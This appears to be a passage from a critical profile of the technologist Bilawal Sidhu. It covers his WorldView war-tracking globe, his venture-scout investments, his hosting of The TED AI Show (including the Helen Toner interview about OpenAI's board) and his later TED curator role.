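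His reading of the satellites is less well supported. He noticed American, Chinese, Russian and European satellites over Iran around the time of the strikes, and guessed that some were recording the targets beforehand and others the damage. But an imaging satellite in low orbit passes over or near Iran on most days, and it doesn't necessarily take a picture when it does. With dozens on the globe, some would have been near almost any explosion. Sidhu would have needed to compare the day with an ordinary week to show that anything was unusual. Operators do occasionally move satellites for a crisis. *Responding to OSINT*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the company BlackSky changed the planned orbits of two satellites before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

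People who liked WorldView compared it with Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. Some declared Palantir finished, and one of its co-founders replied that the company's advantage was its secure, large-scale systems that handle classified data. Sidhu agreed. He also said that journalists and open-source investigators wanted access, and that founders of defence companies had told him his visuals were far ahead of systems the Pentagon was buying. These endorsements come from Sidhu, but Al Jazeera was interested enough to have him as a guest on *How do you track a war in real time* (2026) on 8 March. He promised to open WorldView to the public in April.

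He found it "insane" that he could do this alone after years of working on maps with talented engineers. But the weekend project was a smaller task, because WorldView put a new interface on data that other people had already collected, while the engineers at Google had to create the map. It still showed how easy it had become to build such an interface.

*Situational Unawareness* (2026), Tyler McBrien's essay for *The Baffler*, treats the cheapness of dashboards like WorldView as part of the problem. McBrien describes a rush of them around the start of the war, and argues that most people can't draw sound conclusions from so much information on one screen. He says a polished design makes the information look authoritative, and users start to see patterns in noise. He recalls the amateur investigators who named innocent people after the 2013 Boston bombing. He contrasts them with the research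 group Bellingcat, which reconstructed a shooting in Minneapolis by synchronising five videos. The satellite passages in Sidhu's video are a fair example of what worries McBrien, but the air-traffic passages are closer to Bellingcat's work.

The privacy complaints were less developed. A partisan Canadian blog post, *Bilawal Sidhu's God's Eye View* (2026), called WorldView part of a "digital colonialism" that puts Western technology ahead of privacy and national sovereignty. Most replies in a privacy forum thread titled *WorldView* were admiring. One user called the project "scary" and thought that adding access to security cameras would bring it close to the real Palantir. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because following people on the street would be much more objectionable than following planes, ships and satellites, as the Iran replay did.

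CSIS gives the strongest reason to worry about such data in wartime, although it doesn't discuss WorldView. Between November 2023 and June 2024, the Houthi movement in Yemen used public ship tracking to help it attack roughly 50 vessels, killing three people. During the Iran war, the satellite company Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by four days, then by two weeks, and later released them only case by case. A replay made after the event is of little use to an attacker. A live globe is riskier, although an attacker can already get ships' positions from a tracking subscription. CSIS favours temporary limits on the most sensitive data over broad restrictions, which would mostly affect the companies that supply a globe like Sidhu's.

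### Clients and investments

In 2024 Sidhu said that X paid him about $100 every two weeks, or about $2,600 a year, which he called "not a living". He also advises clients, and since February 2024 he has been a venture scout for Andreessen Horowitz, a large Silicon Valley investment firm. A scout works outside the firm, finds start-ups and invests in them on its behalf, usually for a share of any profit. He has stakes in AI start-ups such as Pika, which makes one of the video generators he uses.

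Scouting suits him because he tries new tools for a living and hears about them early. It also gives him a financial interest in some of the products he covers. He had been a scout for about three months when TED made him host of The TED AI Show, where he interviews people in the AI industry. When he described his process to O'Shaughnessy, he named Pika alongside two of its competitors and didn't mention a stake, though it isn't clear whether he held one at the time. His financial interest may also affect his view of training data, because a rule that made AI companies pay independent artists would raise costs for businesses like Pika.

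## How Sidhu came to host The TED AI Show, and what followed

Sidhu first worked with TED as a speaker. On 20 April 2023, around the time he left Google, he gave a talk in Vancouver in a session that TED (2023) devoted to AI and art. Another speaker, Eileen Isagon Skyers, showed work by artists who use AI. One of them, Claire Silver, was the third guest on Sidhu's podcast a year later.

His talk was about blending reality and imagination. According to Video Highlight's *The AI-Powered Tools Supercharging Your Imagination*, he traced the idea to his childhood obsession with computer graphics, then described how AI had sped up the work. TED said in the notes to TED Tech's *The AI-powered tools supercharging your imagination*, a podcast version of the talk, that anyone could use these tools, "often within just minutes". It gave the example of 3D scans that let people redesign the physical world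 in real time.

A scan of a living room records where the walls and furniture are. If someone gives an image generator that layout and asks for a 1920s hotel lobby, the generator can change every surface and leave the sofa where it is. Without the layout, it would draw a different room each time.

TED's promise about the scanning was optimistic. Sidhu has said that the talk covered NeRFs, and on the last episode of his podcast he recalled that to make one he used to need a powerful graphics card, or had to beg someone at Google for time on its specialised chips, and then waited for hours. Phone apps were only beginning to remove the need for such equipment.

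### From speaker to host

According to his career profile, Sidhu began a role at TED in December 2023, eight months after the talk. TED released a 72-second trailer for the podcast on 16 April 2024, during that year's conference. The blurb on Chartable (2024) was aimed at listeners who were "optimistic, pessimistic, or somewhere in between" about AI. In the first full episode, released on 21 May, Sidhu and the human rights activist Sam Gregory discussed whether AI was destroying people's sense of reality. Less than five months earlier, Sidhu's fake aliens had convinced some viewers on TikTok.

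TED, the producers and Sidhu do not seem to have publicly explained why he got the job. TED introduced him to listeners as a "creative technologist and former TED speaker". In his speaker biography, TED also mentioned his Google products, his more than a million followers on YouTube and TikTok, and his work with Warner Music and the band Gorillaz.

Anything beyond that is inference. TED often chooses practitioners rather than broadcasters to host its podcasts. The organisational psychologist Adam Grant hosts *ReThinking*, two leadership coaches host *Fixable*, and a doctor hosts TED's health podcast. Sidhu fits that pattern as a technologist who had already spoken at the conference, and he had an audience and plenty of practice explaining graphics software. TED may also have chosen him for a practical reason, such as his availability after leaving Google. The December date suggests that TED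 was working with him well before it announced the show.

### The format and the audience

The Toner and McClendon interviews came at opposite ends of the show's run but have the same structure. Sidhu introduces the subject, interviews the guest, breaks in with recorded explanations, and ends by telling listeners what he made of the conversation. He paused the McClendon interview to explain Gaussian splatting, comparing the splats' shifting colours to car paint in sunlight.

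Sidhu was good at restating what a guest had just said. McClendon described a newer positioning method at Niantic, which trains a neural network on players' video scans of each place. Sidhu explained that the network returns a position from a photo, without the older step of matching details to a stored map. He suggested that this might work better when a place changes. McClendon agreed and said that fallen leaves on the pavement could interfere with the older method (TED).

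TED made the show with Cosmic Standard, a production company. The credits for the Toner episode include producers, editors, a showrunner and two fact-checkers, so a team probably helped write the introductions and asides. It is hard to know which questions were Sidhu's own.

MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast The TED AI Show* lists episodes on film dubbing, hiring software, weather forecasting, brain sensors, military research and the United Nations' plans for AI. In one episode, Sidhu and his producer Dominic Girard tested ChatGPT's voice mode and asked, among other things, whether it could pronounce "Bilawal".

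Of the 25 original episodes, 12 featured someone from a company with AI technology to promote, including Meta, GitHub and Nvidia (twice). About nine featured critics or outside analysts, such as the AI sceptic Gary Marcus and Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who investigates hiring software. The mix is fair, though company guests had the most to gain from a friendly host.

The show reportedly reached 1.1 million downloads over its first eight episodes, an average of about 137,500 each. Those eight ran from 21 May to 9 July 2024 and included the Toner interview, which made headlines, so a typical episode may have had fewer. Subscribers also don't play every episode that their podcast apps download automatically. Pod Engine's *The TED AI Show* lists 162 ratings on Spotify and Apple's US store, averaging 4.5 out of 5, but few listeners leave ratings.

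### Helen Toner on OpenAI

Helen Toner studies AI policy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). She was on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when it dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Altman returned within a week, and Toner resigned soon afterwards.

Sidhu met Helen Toner at TED's 2024 conference, where she gave a talk on governing AI (CSET's *Helen Toner at TED2024* (2024)). The TED AI Show released their interview on 28 May as *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). He admitted at the start that the news coverage had led him to see her as either a pessimist blocking progress or someone using safety to gain power. Then he asked for "the long version" of what had happened at OpenAI and let her talk.

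Toner said that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. She gave four examples:

- The directors learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from Twitter.
- Altman didn't tell them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company.
- He repeatedly gave them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they couldn't tell how well those were working.
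- After Toner co-wrote a paper that seemed to favour OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

The last of these happened in late October 2023, when the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. That month, two executives told them that they could not trust him either. According to Toner, the executives used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots as evidence. The four directors who voted him out told almost nobody beforehand except their lawyers, because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them.

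Sidhu then asked why there had been so much pressure to bring Altman back. Toner said employees believed the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned with a board of his choosing. Some were about to make a lot of money from a share sale, and others cared about their colleagues and their work. She also said people who had suffered under Altman were afraid to speak against him.

She also said that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had fired him, and no one on the podcast challenged this. Y Combinator's co-founder Paul Graham denied it two days later, saying the firm had asked Altman to choose between the two jobs.

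Sidhu asked nothing more about the dismissal. His two open questions did draw out the news, which came in Toner's long answers. But because he had launched products himself, he was well placed to ask whether OpenAI's staff had thought of ChatGPT as a major launch. Two of the company's current directors later wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. That makes it look less like OpenAI was hiding the launch from the board, though a board set up to oversee the company could still expect to be told about a public release.

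He also didn't ask why the directors hadn't raised their concerns with Altman before firing him. OpenAI had published this criticism in March, in its summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale. Toner's account of the secrecy explains why the directors feared warning him, but not how they could be sure of the executives' accusations without hearing his side.

### Helen Toner on regulation

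Sidhu's questions became more specific when he turned to regulation, the subject of most of the episode. He described ways companies were already using AI and asked what was wrong with them. Madison Square Garden in New York had used facial recognition to keep out lawyers whose firms were suing its parent company. A security video from a café showed how long each customer had stayed and how many drinks each barista had made. Sidhu worried that the owner could use the video to fire slower workers, and asked how such monitoring could be legal.

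Toner replied that the United States had no federal privacy law. She thought a barista who notices that a regular stays for hours was harmless, but a system that records every customer and sells the data was not, because of its scale. She opposed a total ban on police use of facial recognition but wanted people to have a way to challenge mistakes. Her example was a woman who was eight months pregnant when police jailed her because of a false match.

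She did not think AI needed a single set of rules. Laws against discrimination already apply to software, and the agencies that oversee banks and cars can handle AI in their own fields, if they have enough staff. The difficult cases are the most advanced systems, because experts disagree about where the technology is going and politicians can't tell whom to believe.

So Toner preferred rules that would first give the government more information. She praised a requirement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order that companies training especially advanced systems report certain details to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day before the last episode of Sidhu's podcast.

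His best question was about enforcement. Many AI models were already free to download, and he couldn't see how a government would control their use without monitoring every computer. Toner pointed to measures between "total anarchy" and that kind of surveillance. Hugging Face, a website where people share models, had removed some harmful ones, which made them harder to find. Social media companies could also suppress harmful images, even though they couldn't stop people from making them. Sidhu agreed, and that August he made much the same argument about deepfakes to O'Shaughnessy.

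Toner's own fear was that society could gradually hand its important decisions to machines that don't understand what makes a life worthwhile, which is less dramatic than a single disaster. She mentioned the film *WALL-E*, in which people sit in moving chairs with endless entertainment and food. She said companies have good commercial reasons to give people what they want at each moment.

In his closing remarks, Sidhu said he had expected her to always want more laws but found her balanced. He argued that technologists know the most about AI but also profit from it, so they shouldn't write the rules alone. He criticised India for telling companies to get approval for every AI model, a demand it soon dropped, and said refusing to talk to governments would produce more bad laws.

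That is a sensible position on regulation, but it avoids the harder half of the interview, in which Toner accused one of the people in the OpenAI affair of lying. Sidhu had introduced the affair as a case of "incentives being misaligned amongst some really smart people". Better incentives might not have prevented lying, and he never returned to whether he believed her.

### The news coverage and OpenAI's reply

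Fortune (2024) reported the accusations the next day, including the remark about Twitter. Toner had posted that this was her first long interview since the OpenAI investigation closed, which helps explain the interest. It also helped that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, had resigned two weeks earlier.

The producers sent Altman a transcript only a couple of hours before Sidhu recorded the end of the episode. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, replied that he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues". He said the WilmerHale review had found that Altman's dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. He added that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's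 return.

Taylor did not deny any of Toner's examples. Toner said the directors acted because of what Altman had told the board, and Taylor's list covers only statements to outsiders, so the list is also compatible with her account. Sidhu read Taylor's reply in full but didn't point this out. He had too little time before release to ask Toner about the reply.

A more direct contradiction came on 30 May, when Taylor and another director, Larry Summers, responded to an article in *The Economist* by Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also left the board. Taylor and Summers called Altman "highly forthcoming", according to Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024). But they joined the board after the dismissal, so their experience is little evidence of how he had treated their predecessors.

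### What listeners heard about his investments

Sidhu did not mention his investments or his work as a venture scout in either the Toner or the McClendon episode. He may have mentioned them in other episodes, though no published episode description mentions them. He did tell listeners about his shared history with McClendon at Google.

The omission matters more in the Toner episode because Andreessen Horowitz, the firm he scouts for, had invested in OpenAI. There is no sign that this softened his conclusions. He argued for outside regulation, whereas the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto the previous October against slowing AI down. Still, listeners should have been told. The connection was public elsewhere, and fxguide's *fxpodcast #371* introduces him as the show's host and a scout for the firm.

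### The end of the run

Sidhu announced his departure at the end of the McClendon episode on 21 January 2025. He called it the last episode of season one, put the total at 25, and said he would become a guest curator, bringing people who work in technology and AI to TED's stage. He gave no reason. He told listeners he would be back "not as the host of the show, but as the guest", so he evidently expected the show to continue.

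No second season had appeared by July 2026, but podcast directories make the show look longer and more recent than it was. MyPodcastData lists the trailer, the 25 original episodes and 11 programmes borrowed from other podcasts, for a total of 37 items. Six of the borrowed programmes, including a repeat of Sidhu's own TED talk, filled a summer break in 2024, and two more filled gaps that autumn.

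TED added the other three episodes after Sidhu left. Two came in April 2025, including one from a cryptocurrency podcast made by Andreessen Horowitz. There is no evidence that he arranged it. The latest, from July 2026, is an episode of TED Tech about living next to a data centre. Pod Engine still lists Sidhu as the host of The TED AI Show.

### The Schmidt interview and the curator role

On 11 April 2025, Sidhu interviewed Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and chairman, on stage at TED's conference. In TED's *The AI Revolution Is Underhyped* (2025), Schmidt argues that AI is advancing so fast that systems will do even the most complex tasks on their own, and that people will have to engage with AI to stay relevant.

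The transcript in Coconote's *Eric Schmidt's Insights on AI Development* begins with a photograph from 2016. Sidhu asked what Schmidt had seen then that others had missed. Schmidt cited AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go. He said that in the second game it made a move nobody had seen in 2,500 years of Go.

The opening was generous to Schmidt because it assumed he had been right. Sidhu had presented the opposite view nine months earlier, when he devoted an episode to Marcus, who thinks generative AI is overhyped, but Schmidt was making his case on TED's main stage.

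Sidhu then worked as technology curator for TED2026. On 14 April 2026 he also spoke on stage there with Sam Wickert, a co-founder of SoKrispyMedia, the studio whose VR films he had written about for Google in 2018. It is less clear which other speakers he brought to TED. TED's *Bold ideas, big stakes* (2026) names four other curators of that day's talks, including Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy and a guest on Sidhu's podcast in 2024.

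His investments matter more in this job than they did on the podcast. An interviewer can ask a founder difficult questions, but a curator helps decide which founders get to speak at all, and a TED talk can help a start-up raise money. A scout who helps choose speakers could therefore benefit from his own choices, even unintentionally. AWE, an augmented reality conference, mentions both jobs in one sentence of its 2027 biography of him.
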